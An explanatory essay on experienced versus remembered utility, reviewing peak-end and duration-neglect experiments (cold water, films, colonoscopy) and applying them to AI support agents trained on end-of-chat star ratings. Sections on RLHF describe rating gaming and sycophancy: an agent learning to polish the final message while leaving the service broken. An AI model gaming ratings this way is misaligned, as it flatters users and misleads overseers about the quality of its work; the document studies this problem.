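# Experienced and remembered utility, and how agents can game ratings given at the end of an interaction

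## Experience as it happens, the memory of it, and the rating at the end

Experienced utility and remembered utility both measure how good or bad an episode was for the person who went through it. Experienced utility is the sum of what the person felt from moment to moment, and remembered utility is their judgment of the episode once it is over. The two often differ. This difference has long interested psychologists and economists, and it now matters to engineers too because companies train AI systems on human ratings. People rate a conversation from memory when it ends, so an agent that learns from these ratings can score well by improving the parts they remember.

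A customer asks an airline's AI support agent to refund the fare for a cancelled flight. Over nearly forty minutes of chat, the agent asks for her booking number three times, sends her to a form that will not load, and quotes a rule about a kind of ticket she does not have. In its last message, the agent apologises, explains what went wrong, tells her that it has approved the refund and that the money will arrive within five working days, and wishes her a better trip next time. A rating prompt appears under that message, and she gives five stars out of five.

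The five stars might reflect her relief, her opinion of the last message, her expectation that the refund will come, or her willingness to use the chat again rather than telephone. They probably don't measure her experience over the whole forty minutes, most of which she spent annoyed. A company that uses the stars to train the agent needs to know which of these different quantities it is collecting.

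### Moment, experienced, remembered and decision utility

Economists and psychologists have long used the same word, utility, for most of these quantities. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished its meanings.

Kahneman and colleagues start from moment utility (they call it instant utility), which is how good or bad an experience is for a person at one instant. The customer could report hers by moving a slider while she waits for the agent to reply. The slider needs a marked middle for "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", because without a zero nobody could tell whether one more minute at a given reading makes an episode better or worse. They compare this middle to the temperature at which a hand feels neither hot nor cold, which people readily recognise.

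Experienced utility is moment utility added up over the whole episode. If $u(t)$ is the slider's reading at time $t$, and the episode runs from 0 to $T$, then

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt,$$

which is the area between the curve and the zero line, with stretches below the line counting as negative. Put some invented numbers on the customer's chat, using a scale from −10 to +10. Thirty-eight minutes at −3 and two minutes at +6 give −114 + 12 = −102. If the agent had wasted only four minutes before the same two-minute ending, the sum would have been −12 + 12 = 0. Every extra bad minute costs the same as the one before it.

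(Readers who go to the 1997 paper will find different labels. There the sum is "total utility", and "experienced utility" is a family name that covers both the feeling of the moment and the later memory of it.)

Remembered utility is a person's overall evaluation of an episode after it has ended. Researchers measure it by asking the person how the whole episode was. Experiments suggest that the answer depends on the most intense moment and the final one (the peak-end rule) and that the episode's length has little effect (duration neglect), so the answer can differ from the sum of the person's moment-by-moment experience.

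Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. An observer infers it from behaviour, such as whether the customer opens the chat next time or how much she would pay to speak to a human instead.

Kahneman and colleagues illustrate how poorly choices can reflect experience with a story about a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very unequal experienced utility.

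Most people remember their shocks, but they still have only the memory to go on. Kahneman and colleagues argue that remembered utility is therefore the only kind people can learn to maximise through personal experience. Pomona College's *Experienced Utility* (2023), a set of course notes on later work by Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger, recommends remembered utility for predicting what people will do and experienced utility for finding out how their days go. An airline, for example, would do well to ask different questions to find out whether a customer will return and what the flight was like for her.

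Whoever measures an episode partly decides where it ends. One example in the 1997 paper is a safari in Kenya, counted as a single extended outcome together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The pleasure of remembering the safari therefore counts as more moment utility and is added to the sum. The customer's experience may also continue after the chat. She may tell the story at dinner, and she may spend the next week checking her bank balance.

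Her five stars come closest to remembered utility, since she gives them afterwards and from memory, but other judgements affect them too. A question about "your agent" invites her to judge the agent's competence and manners, and someone can have a miserable time with an agent she considers excellent. Her rating may also reflect how she feels about the refund.

### Bentham's utility and the economists'

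The title *Back to Bentham?* refers to an older meaning of "utility". In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and by utility he meant the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or prevent pain. In the fourth chapter he explains how to measure it. A pleasure is worth more if it is more intense or lasts longer (its certainty and nearness count too), and to judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains. Nineteenth-century economists kept this meaning, but their successors gradually abandoned it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should work only with the order in which people rank things. In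 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without mentioning mental states. Most economists did not fully follow him, but utility had come to mean a number that represents what people prefer or choose.

Kahneman and colleagues wanted to bring back experienced utility alongside decision utility. Economists had two standard reasons for leaving it out. The first was that nobody can observe another person's pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the loudness of a noise is just as private, and psychologists measure it routinely. The second was that choices already carry all the information, because a rational person picks whatever will feel best. The example of the man with the toasters is meant to cast doubt on this. Bentham thought that pain and pleasure settle what people ought to do, but Kahneman and colleagues make a narrower claim early in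 the 1997 paper. They apply experienced utility only where someone has separately judged that experience is a relevant standard for the outcome.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

Human judgements, such as star ratings, usually affect an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge a response. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use a reward model because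 this last step needs far more scores than people could supply.

The judgements are most often comparisons. A person sees responses A and B and picks one, and the reward model learns to give each a number $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose A or B, and a much higher score for A means that they will almost certainly choose A. A company that has collected star ratings can train the reward model to predict them directly, and it can also use clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same loop for ChatGPT and reports that an update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

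Developers now use RLHF alongside training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. No program can check whether a customer had a good experience during a forty-minute conversation, so people's judgments remain the obvious source of training data for conversations like hers.

The trouble with this procedure goes by the name of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a conversation's rating is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Among conversations whose rating is $d$ points above average, quality is above average by only

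$$d \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

on average. If quality and error vary equally, that is half of $d$. An agent that has pushed its ratings up by one point has gained half a point of quality, and an agent that has pushed them up by four points has gained two. The gap between rating and quality has grown from half a point to two, simply because selecting for high ratings also selects for lucky errors.

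In that example quality still rises, though more slowly than the rating, but it can also fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the same arithmetic and note that it cannot by itself produce the pattern they observed, in which true quality first improves and then gets worse as training raises the reward model's score. For quality to fall, there must be another problem, such as errors that follow a pattern the agent can exploit at quality's expense. If warm phrasing earns stars whether or not the form loads, an agent can earn more stars by getting warmer while the form stays broken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that too much optimisation against any reward model may produce outputs that score highly but that people do not prefer.

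Developers usually limit over-optimisation with a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts away from the model it started as. Lambert still regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is itself a learned guess. A substitute reward is called unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier work proving that, in any environment and for any true reward, only trivial substitutes are guaranteed to be unhackable, such as a reward that stays the same whatever the agent does.

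Most of this literature is about the gap between the reward model's score and what people would actually say, which more data and a larger reward model can narrow. In the case of the customer's five stars, there is also a gap between what people say and what the company wanted to find out. Better prediction does not narrow this second gap, since a perfect reward model would correctly predict five stars for her forty minutes. Rating gaming is behaviour that raises the rating without a matching gain in what the rating was meant to measure, and it can arise from either gap. It does not require an agent that intends to fool anybody. Training strengthens whatever behaviour went along with high scores, and that will include good endings if they went along with high scores.

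### When to ask

A company can ask for feedback at any of four times, and the customer is in a different position at each.

A turn-level rating is a score for a single message or step, given while the conversation is still going on, such as a thumbs-down on the third request for a booking number. The customer has almost nothing to remember, since the message is in front of her and she is still irritated, but she cannot tell whether the tedious question will lead anywhere. Kahneman and colleagues favour real-time reports of feeling because these avoid the biases of memory, though they concede that retrospective reports are much easier to get. However, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a message is not quite a report of feeling, because she might approve of a message that clearly explains some bad news and feel worse for having read it.

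The end of an interaction is the most convenient time to ask for a rating. The airline's stars are collected then, as one score for the whole conversation, given before its consequences are known. The customer has now seen the whole conversation, but the last message is the freshest and the only one still on her screen. She knows only what the agent told her about the refund, and her five stars will stand even if the money never arrives. Laboratories often collect their data near this point too. According to Lambert, developers who gather preferences on a conversation of several turns normally do so only on the final turn. Those preferences are narrower than the airline's stars, since the rater compares possible last replies and does not score the conversation as a whole.

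Suppose the airline waits until the five working days are up before asking the customer for a rating. Her score will then be a hindsight rating, which is one given after the rater has seen what followed from the interaction, or a simulation of it. She has looked at her account by now and can judge the agent's promise by what happened. But her memory of the chat has had a week to fade, and the outcome may affect how she remembers it. The forty minutes may seem reasonable if the money came, while the friendly last message may look like a way of getting rid of her if it didn't.

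Months later, the customer knows things she couldn't have known earlier, such as whether she still flies with the airline and whether she now relies on the chat for problems she used to solve herself. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an OpenAI statement about the same April update, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting enough for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Feedback collected this late would help with that, but it is hard to use. By then the customer may remember the chat as one sentence ("they were hopeless, but I got my money back"), and she has had other flights and chats since, so neither she nor the airline can easily tell how much of her present opinion comes from that forty-minute chat.

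## The experiments behind the peak-end rule and duration neglect

The claim that people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its ending comes mainly from a few experiments that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors published between 1992 and 2003. Participants watched unpleasant films, held a hand in cold water or underwent a medical examination. In the simplest experiment they only read numbers.

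### 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4

Varey and Kahneman (1992) told participants that somebody had been through something unpleasant, such as a loud drilling noise, and had rated the discomfort every five minutes from 0 to 10. Participants saw the ratings and judged how bad the whole episode had been. One episode was rated 2-5-8 and another 2-5-8-4. The second episode added five more minutes of discomfort to the first, yet participants judged it much milder.

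Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, report that a simple rule reproduces these judgments quite accurately. It uses only two of the ratings:

$$\text{remembered utility} = w \times \text{peak} + (1 - w) \times \text{end}$$

Here the peak is the most intense moment, the end is the final one, and $w$ is the weight on the peak, between 0 and 1. For unpleasant episodes, discomfort ratings are easier to use, and a higher result then means a worse memory. With equal weights ($w = 1/2$), the episodes have the following scores.

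| Episode | Total discomfort | Plain average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The episode with more discomfort gets the milder score. This holds even with unequal weights, as long as the end has some weight, because the longer episode scores $4 + 4w$, which is then below 8. Adding a stretch of discomfort that never exceeds the peak changes the score by $(1 - w)$ times the change in discomfort at the end, regardless of how long the stretch lasts.

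Across all the episodes, which lasted 15 to 35 minutes, the average of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments. Duration accounted for another 3%.

Adding the 4 also lowers the plain average slightly. So the reversal by itself shows that people weren't adding up the discomfort, but they could have been averaging all of it. The evidence for the peak and the end in particular is how much milder the longer episode seemed and how well the peak and end ratings predicted the judgments. The later experiments are ambiguous in the same way, and a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), found the peak-end effect comparable to that of the overall average.

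Judging 2-5-8-4 to be milder violates a principle called temporal monotonicity, which says that adding pain to the end of an episode can never make the episode better, and adding pleasure can never make it worse. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues derive it from two assumptions. The first is that extending an episode by, say, five minutes in which the person feels neither good nor bad shouldn't change its total value. The second is that making some moments of an episode worse shouldn't improve the whole. So if those five minutes are unpleasant instead of neutral, the longer episode cannot be better than the original.

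People seem to accept the principle when they can see that it applies. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare a long and a short profile side by side almost always choose the one with less discomfort, and that violations appear when people judge the profiles one at a time. The airline's customer also rates one chat at a time, without seeing a shorter version to compare with her forty-minute chat.

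### Film clips

Someone reading a row of numbers has no feelings of their own to remember, so Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students at Berkeley a series of short films without plots. Some were pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier, a puppy playing with a flower), and others were horrible (victims of the Holocaust, an amputation). Each of the twelve test clips had a short version of about half a minute and a long version roughly three times that length. Every student saw the short versions of half the clips and the long versions of the other half.

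While watching each clip, the students moved a slider that lit green lights for good feelings and red lights for bad ones, and a computer recorded the slider's position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall. The slider measured moment utility and the mark measured remembered utility, so Fredrickson and Kahneman could check which parts of the slider record predicted the overall rating.

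The sum of peak and end correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for duration were only 0.13 and 0.25, and they dropped to roughly zero once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for peak and end. Students rated the long unpleasant clips worse than the short ones (65 against 55 out of 100), but their displeasure had also grown while they watched, and this growth explained the difference.

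One pleasant clip showed waves breaking on a beach. Students who saw 29 seconds of it rated it 51 out of 100 on average, and students who saw 100 seconds rated it 45, even though the average slider reading stayed on the pleasant side throughout. Only sixteen students saw each version, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

The films are better evidence for duration neglect than for the importance of endings. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted ratings better (0.76) than peak and end together, and the end added almost nothing once the peak was known. This may be because the clips got harder to bear as they went on, which made the peak and the end nearly the same measure (they correlated at 0.91). Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each student's average feeling over the clip, but left it out because it gave them no new information. For the same reason, the films do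 little to favour the peak-end rule over a plain average.

Moving a slider might make people pay unusual attention to peaks and endings. In a second study, 96 students watched the same clips without one and then ranked them, supposedly to help the researchers put together a pleasant videotape and an unpleasant one. Half the students knew about the ranking beforehand, while the others learned of it only afterwards and had to rely on memory. Duration again had little effect. For unpleasant clips, its correlation with the ranking was 0.24 among students who knew in advance and 0.12 among those who didn't, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

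The delay had a more surprising effect on the pleasant films, moving the puppy up in the rankings and the waves down. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculate that the students working from memory had partly ranked the idea of each film, and a puppy with a flower is a more appealing idea than waves, regardless of which film was nicer to watch.

### Why a few moments might stand for the whole

To explain these results, Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow a line from the novelist Milan Kundera: "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". On this snapshot account, a person judges a whole episode by recalling a few moments and averaging the feelings that go with them. The episode's length doesn't enter into that average. Longer episodes would count for more if people replayed them like films, because each minute could add to the total.

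Formally, each moment gets a weight, and the weights add up to one however long the episode lasts. The peak-end rule is the special case in which all the weight goes to the peak and the end. *Back to Bentham?* calls the result a "representative moment", which is more like a collage than an exact memory of any one instant.

People can neglect duration even when they remember how long something took. The students who watched the films estimated that the long versions were about twice the length of the short ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman think that duration doesn't come to mind when people are asked how something was, and they suggest that drawing attention to it could reduce the neglect. If they are right, an airline that asks "How was your chat?" may get a different answer from one that first asks how long the chat took.

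*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) summarises Fredrickson's explanation of why people remember the peak and the end more than other moments. People learn from the peak how enjoyable or threatening an experience can get, and from the end that they can get through it. Both would help someone decide whether to face the same thing again.

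An experiment from Fredrickson's doctoral research fits this explanation. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions and then gave their overall impression of the relationship. For those who believed the conversations were over, this impression closely matched how they had felt during the last one. There was no such match for those who expected to continue on another day. Both groups had just finished their third conversation, so recency can't explain the difference.

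The end of an experience can also keep earlier feelings from affecting how people later evaluate it. Carmon and Kahneman put people in simulated queues and recorded their feelings while they waited and their later evaluations. People who joined an unusually short queue felt good, apparently because they hoped to be done quickly, and kept feeling good for quite a while even if the queue moved slowly. When they gave up hope, their mood dropped sharply. Their later evaluations reflected the disappointment and none of the pleasant waiting. The peak-end formula has no term for this, and Fredrickson and Kahneman say that other things matter too, such as how fast an experience is getting better or worse.

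The formula is also hard to apply to the airline chat because the chat mixes bad moments with good ones. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues point out that the episodes in their experiments were short, the participants were passive, and no episode combined pleasant and unpleasant moments. In the invented example from earlier, the customer spent 38 minutes at −3 and two minutes at +6. If her peak is the most intense feeling of either kind, the formula gives +6. If it is her worst moment, equal weights give +1.5. Both scores are positive, although her experience added up to −102, and both would be the same if the agent had wasted four minutes instead of 38. But these calculations apply the rule beyond the cases that supported it, and in *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) found that the rule did worse than a plain average for a film that mixed pleasant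 and unpleasant moments.

### Cold water and the choice to repeat it

A distorted memory matters more if people rely on it when deciding what to do. Ratings alone can't show whether they do, so in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) gave people a choice with real consequences.

Experimenters told 32 male students to expect three unpleasant trials with cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most people find less painful but still painful. Half the students did the short trial first. After both trials, each student chose which one to repeat for the third.

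Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though the short one would have meant less pain. The long trial contained the same minute as the short one, followed by another half-minute of discomfort. In a replication with 37 new participants who did not report their discomfort as it happened, 24 made the same choice.

Zero is the right benchmark for people who want as little pain as possible and know which trial has less. Among students who couldn't tell the trials apart or didn't care, about half would choose the long trial. Over both experiments, 46 of 69 people, or two in three, chose it, which is a less dramatic result when compared with half than with zero.

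The pattern within the group is more persuasive evidence for the peak-end rule than the overall share. During the trials, the students turned a knob to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Averaging the peak and the end gives these students a score of about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so the rule predicts that they will prefer the long trial, and 17 of the 21 did. The other eleven felt little or no relief, so the rule predicts no clear preference for them, and they split six to five in favour of the short trial.

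The students also compared the trials on several scales. On average they correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, but wrongly reported that it had caused less discomfort overall. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparison of discomfort and at only 0.16 with their comparison of duration. Since they answered these questions after choosing, some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice. One student noticed the problem and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

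In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues consider a few good reasons the students might have had for wanting the longer trial and find no support for them. Nobody described the last half-minute as pleasant, and everyone took their hand out as soon as they were allowed to. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so the long one didn't leave people feeling better afterwards. The students apparently compared their memories of the two trials and chose the trial whose memory they disliked less.

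Schreiber and Kahneman later found the same preference with noise. Participants heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. When asked which they would rather hear again, they tended to choose the longer one. Each participant made ten decisions, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and this preference did not change over the series.

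### Colonoscopy

The students chose within minutes of taking their hands out of the water. The neuroscientist Shadmehr (2013) suggests that their memory of the early part may have faded more than their memory of the ending, and that they might have remembered the trials differently a few days later.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 patients undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the body, to rate their pain every minute. Afterwards the patients judged the total pain. Colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration was almost unrelated to how much pain the patients remembered, with a correlation of 0.03. The average of the peak pain and the pain at the end correlated with remembered pain at 0.67. The lithotripsy patients' judgments also followed the peak and the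 last few minutes. Colonoscopy patients evaluated the procedure again a month later, with the same pattern, so the effect does not depend on asking people straight away.

For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain each minute instead of the patient reporting it. The peak and end of the observer's estimates predicted what the patients later remembered just as well (0.71). The doctors neglected duration too. When Redelmeier and Kahneman asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers barely depended on how long the procedure had taken. Neither the doctors nor the people who judged Varey and Kahneman's rows of numbers had felt the pain, so fading memories of pain can't be the whole explanation. Some of the neglect must come from how people evaluate an episode, even when it happened to somebody else.

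But nobody had assigned these patients a gentle or a rough ending, so those whose examinations ended painfully may have differed in other ways that affected their memories. To address this, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients at a Toronto hospital. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but usually hurts less than what comes before. The staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only when the final stage began, so they could not treat the groups differently until then. The patients never learned which group they were in.

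The worst pain was almost the same in both groups (8.0 with the longer ending and 8.1 without), while pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the longer ending and 2.5 without. On a scale from 0 to 10, patients with the longer ending remembered their total discomfort as 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others. Of the patients with the longer ending, 8% ranked the colonoscopy as worse than every other experience on a list of unpleasant events, compared with 14% of the others. The peak-end formula with equal weights would predict a difference of 0.45 points in remembered discomfort, close to the observed 0.5, though patients rated pain and discomfort on different scales.

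This trial is the best evidence among the founding studies that changing an ending changes the memory. It is weaker support for the peak-end rule as an exact description. Among individual patients, average pain correlated with the remembered rating at 0.56, higher than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. The longer ending also added less than a minute to the average procedure, so the trial mostly tested a gentler ending. It provides less evidence about whether people will remember an experience with substantially more pain as less painful.

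Redelmeier and colleagues also tested whether better memories of the procedure made patients more likely to return, because repeat colonoscopies can catch cancer early. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of patients with the longer ending returned, compared with 48% of the others. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. But the group with the ordinary ending also happened to include more patients who were likely to return anyway, such as those with an earlier colonoscopy or an abnormal finding. After adjusting for these differences, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the longer ending raised the odds of returning by 41% (95% confidence interval, 2% to 96%).

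The adjustment is reasonable, but the effect appears only after it and has a wide interval, so it is much less certain than the effect on memory. Patients also had reasons to return or stay away that were unrelated to how they remembered the pain. Some did not need another colonoscopy, and Redelmeier and colleagues did not know what each patient's doctor had advised. Among patients with few of the characteristics that predicted a return, 43% came back after the longer ending and 32% after the ordinary one. Among patients with more of them, the ending made almost no difference (72% against 71%).

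## How strong the effects are and where they fail

The experiments with films, cold water and colonoscopy don't show how large the peak-end effect usually is, or whether it occurs in longer, more ordinary episodes, such as a day at work or a chat with an airline.

In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek and colleagues pooled 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end correlated with people's later evaluations at 0.58 (95% confidence interval, 0.49 to 0.66). The square of this correlation is about a third, which is the share of variation in the evaluations that the peak and end account for. That is a large effect for psychology, and it held across the conditions they examined. It is still far below the 94% that Varey and Kahneman reported when participants saw each episode only as a row of ratings.

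The plain average of all the moments in an episode predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Most other features predicted them less well, including the first moment, the least intense moment (the trough), how much feelings varied, and whether they got better or worse over time (the trend). Duration had essentially no effect.

### Why the average does as well

An experiment on mental effort shows why these two predictors are hard to separate. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) had 401 participants add up digits at a computer for five to nine blocks of roughly a minute each, with the number of blocks chosen at random for each person. After every block, participants rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7. A few minutes after the last block, they rated their total effort and total discomfort.

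| Feature of the episode | Correlation with remembered discomfort | Correlation with remembered effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Peak rating | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Final rating | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| First rating | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Number of blocks | −0.03 | −0.03 |

How long participants worked made no difference to what they remembered, even though some worked almost twice as long as others and the question asked for a total. For effort, the sum of a participant's ratings predicted the remembered total less well (0.58) than the average did. When Hsu and colleagues predicted memories from the peak and end together, adding the average and the first rating improved the prediction only slightly.

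All these ratings go up and down together, because someone who dislikes one minute of a task usually dislikes the others too. Suppose that a person gives $n$ ratings, that the ratings vary equally, and that any two of them correlate at $\rho$ across people. Then each single rating correlates with the average at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With seven ratings and $\rho = 0.6$, this correlation is 0.81 for the last minute's rating and for any other minute's. The ending would therefore predict people's memories well even if everyone remembered the plain average, so correlations like those in the table can't show which rule people follow. Experiments that change only one part of an episode are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

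An airline that uses star ratings only to find out which chats went well may not need to know which rule customers follow. Chats that end well have mostly gone well, so either rule will rank chats roughly correctly.

Averaging is still a form of duration neglect, though. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, where they describe people as averaging the parts of an experience when a sum would usually represent it better. The customer's invented chat (−3 until the last two minutes, then +6) averages −2.55, and the version with only four wasted minutes averages 0. The longer chat has a lower average because the good ending makes up a smaller part of it. But the average can never fall below −3, however long the agent keeps her waiting, while the sum falls by three with every extra minute.

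The peak-end rule and the average differ most when only the ending changes. If an agent makes the last two minutes of a forty-minute interaction one point more pleasant, the average rises by 0.05. The peak-end score rises by 0.5, assuming equal weights and an unchanged peak. Improving the ending therefore raises the agent's rating ten times as much if customers follow the peak-end rule as it does if they average the whole interaction.

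### Days, holidays and stories

For whole days, the average wins. Miron-Shatz (2009) used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide a day into episodes and report how they felt during each one. According to a summary by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, she found in three national samples that the duration-weighted average best predicted how people evaluated their day. This average counts each episode in proportion to its length:

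$$\frac{\sum_i d_i u_i}{\sum_i d_i},$$

where $u_i$ is how the person felt during episode $i$ and $d_i$ is how long it lasted. People largely ignored the end of the day, and peaks mattered mainly when they made comparisons.

The average for a day is its experienced utility divided by its length. Because days are about the same length for everyone, ranking them by average is nearly the same as ranking them by sum, and remembered utility can follow experienced utility fairly closely for this kind of episode. This reasoning doesn't carry over to chats, which vary much more in length.

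Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) studied holidays of 2 to 16 days and found that average happiness over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being, both straight afterwards and a month later. *Memorable meals*, a study of what people ate in daily life, found that the final eating experiences had no significant influence on later evaluations. The paper suggests this is because the last meal in the study was just the last one the researchers asked about. That meal did not complete anything, and the participants presumably went on eating as before. The end of an ordinary day may be unimportant for the same reason.

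The effect may also fade with time. Geng and colleagues (2013) found that the peak and end of a holiday predicted how people remembered it the day after and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. Li and colleagues suggest that people recall an event's details soon afterwards but later rely more on general knowledge about it. The finding is plausible and agrees with the colonoscopy patients, whose memories still followed the peak and end after a month, but it rests on little evidence. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, point out that Geng's study had fewer than 80 participants, used daily reports instead of momentary ones, and did not control for average feelings. In any case, an airline that asks for a star rating as a chat closes collects it when the ending should matter most.

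In Strijbosch's study of a virtual-reality film, the average of viewers' feelings predicted their overall rating better than the peak and end did, but the way those feelings were measured makes the result harder to interpret. The 40 viewers played an android newly brought to life by two scientists, one of whom kills the other and then unplugs the android. Afterwards, viewers retold the story and rated how they had felt during each part. Because these ratings also came from memory, they may resemble the overall rating more than ratings given during the film would have.

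On average, viewers rated the whole film at 5.9, their best moment at 7.3 and their last at 3.8. The peak-end score, the midpoint between best and last, is 5.5, which is closer to 5.9 than the average over the whole film (4.9) is. The average over the film better predicted which viewers would give higher ratings, while the peak-end score was closer to the ratings they gave. Strijbosch and colleagues are right that the peak-end rule doesn't automatically carry over to complicated experiences, but one film with 40 viewers can't establish what should replace it.

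### When people do count the minutes

Duration neglect is weaker when people know how long something should take. Morewedge, Kassam and colleagues (2009) found that people consider duration when judging familiar experiences, such as a ringing telephone or their own commute. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) found that giving people a standard of comparison has a similar effect. Most people can tell at once whether a feeling is bad, but someone who has never held a hand in cold water has little basis for judging whether seventy seconds is a long time to do it.

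Liersch and McKenzie (2009) found that people stopped neglecting duration when they saw an episode as a graph instead of a row of numbers, presumably because a longer episode takes up more space on a graph. This weakens the evidence from the 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 profiles, since some of the neglect there may come from the numerical format.

The little evidence from real services doesn't clearly show that long waits lower ratings. Li and colleagues surveyed 324 outpatients at a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Xinjiang, where waiting is familiar and noticeable. Waiting time was practically unrelated to the patients' trust in their doctor or their ratings of the visit. But these patients were judging the consultation and the doctor, and they may not have blamed the doctor for the queue. An airline customer knows roughly how long a refund request should take and has only the agent to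 blame for a delay, so a forty-minute request might still lower the airline's rating.

### What the question asks for

Scharbert and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how the wording of a question changes the answer. They combined four samples totaling 1,889 people, who reported how happy they were four or five times a day for four weeks. At the end, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." Some participants also answered a second item, chosen at random. They either rated the statement "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" or estimated their average response to the happiness question during the study.

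The table shows how strongly each answer depended on a person's average report, happiest report and last report. A weight of 0.10 means the answer rises by a tenth of a standard deviation when that measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

| Question | Average report | Happiest report | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Past 4 weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
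| Average response | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average is the strongest predictor in every row. The happiest and last reports have a clear influence only on the vaguest question, where together they raise the share of variation explained only from 45.7% to 48.1%. For the question about the past four weeks, only the last report has a detectable effect, and its interval (0.005 to 0.196) barely excludes zero. When people estimate their average response, neither report has a detectable effect.

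The difference between the questions is less certain than it looks in the table. Around 400 people answered each of the two specific questions, compared with 1,889 for the general one. The weight of the last report on the average-response question could be from −0.04 to 0.13, so there may still be a modest end effect. Defining the peak as a single moment is also narrow. When Scharbert and colleagues used each person's happiest week, it had a weight of 0.21 on the average-response question. A precise question seems to reduce the influence of one good moment more than that of one good week.

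More precise questions also reduced exaggeration. People remembered being more anxious and stressed than they had reported at the time. For stress, the gap was 1.13 standard deviations when people were asked about the past four weeks and 0.46 when they were asked for their average response. For anxiety, the gap fell from 1.20 to 0.67. The gap for happiness was much smaller and hardly changed (0.33 and 0.35).

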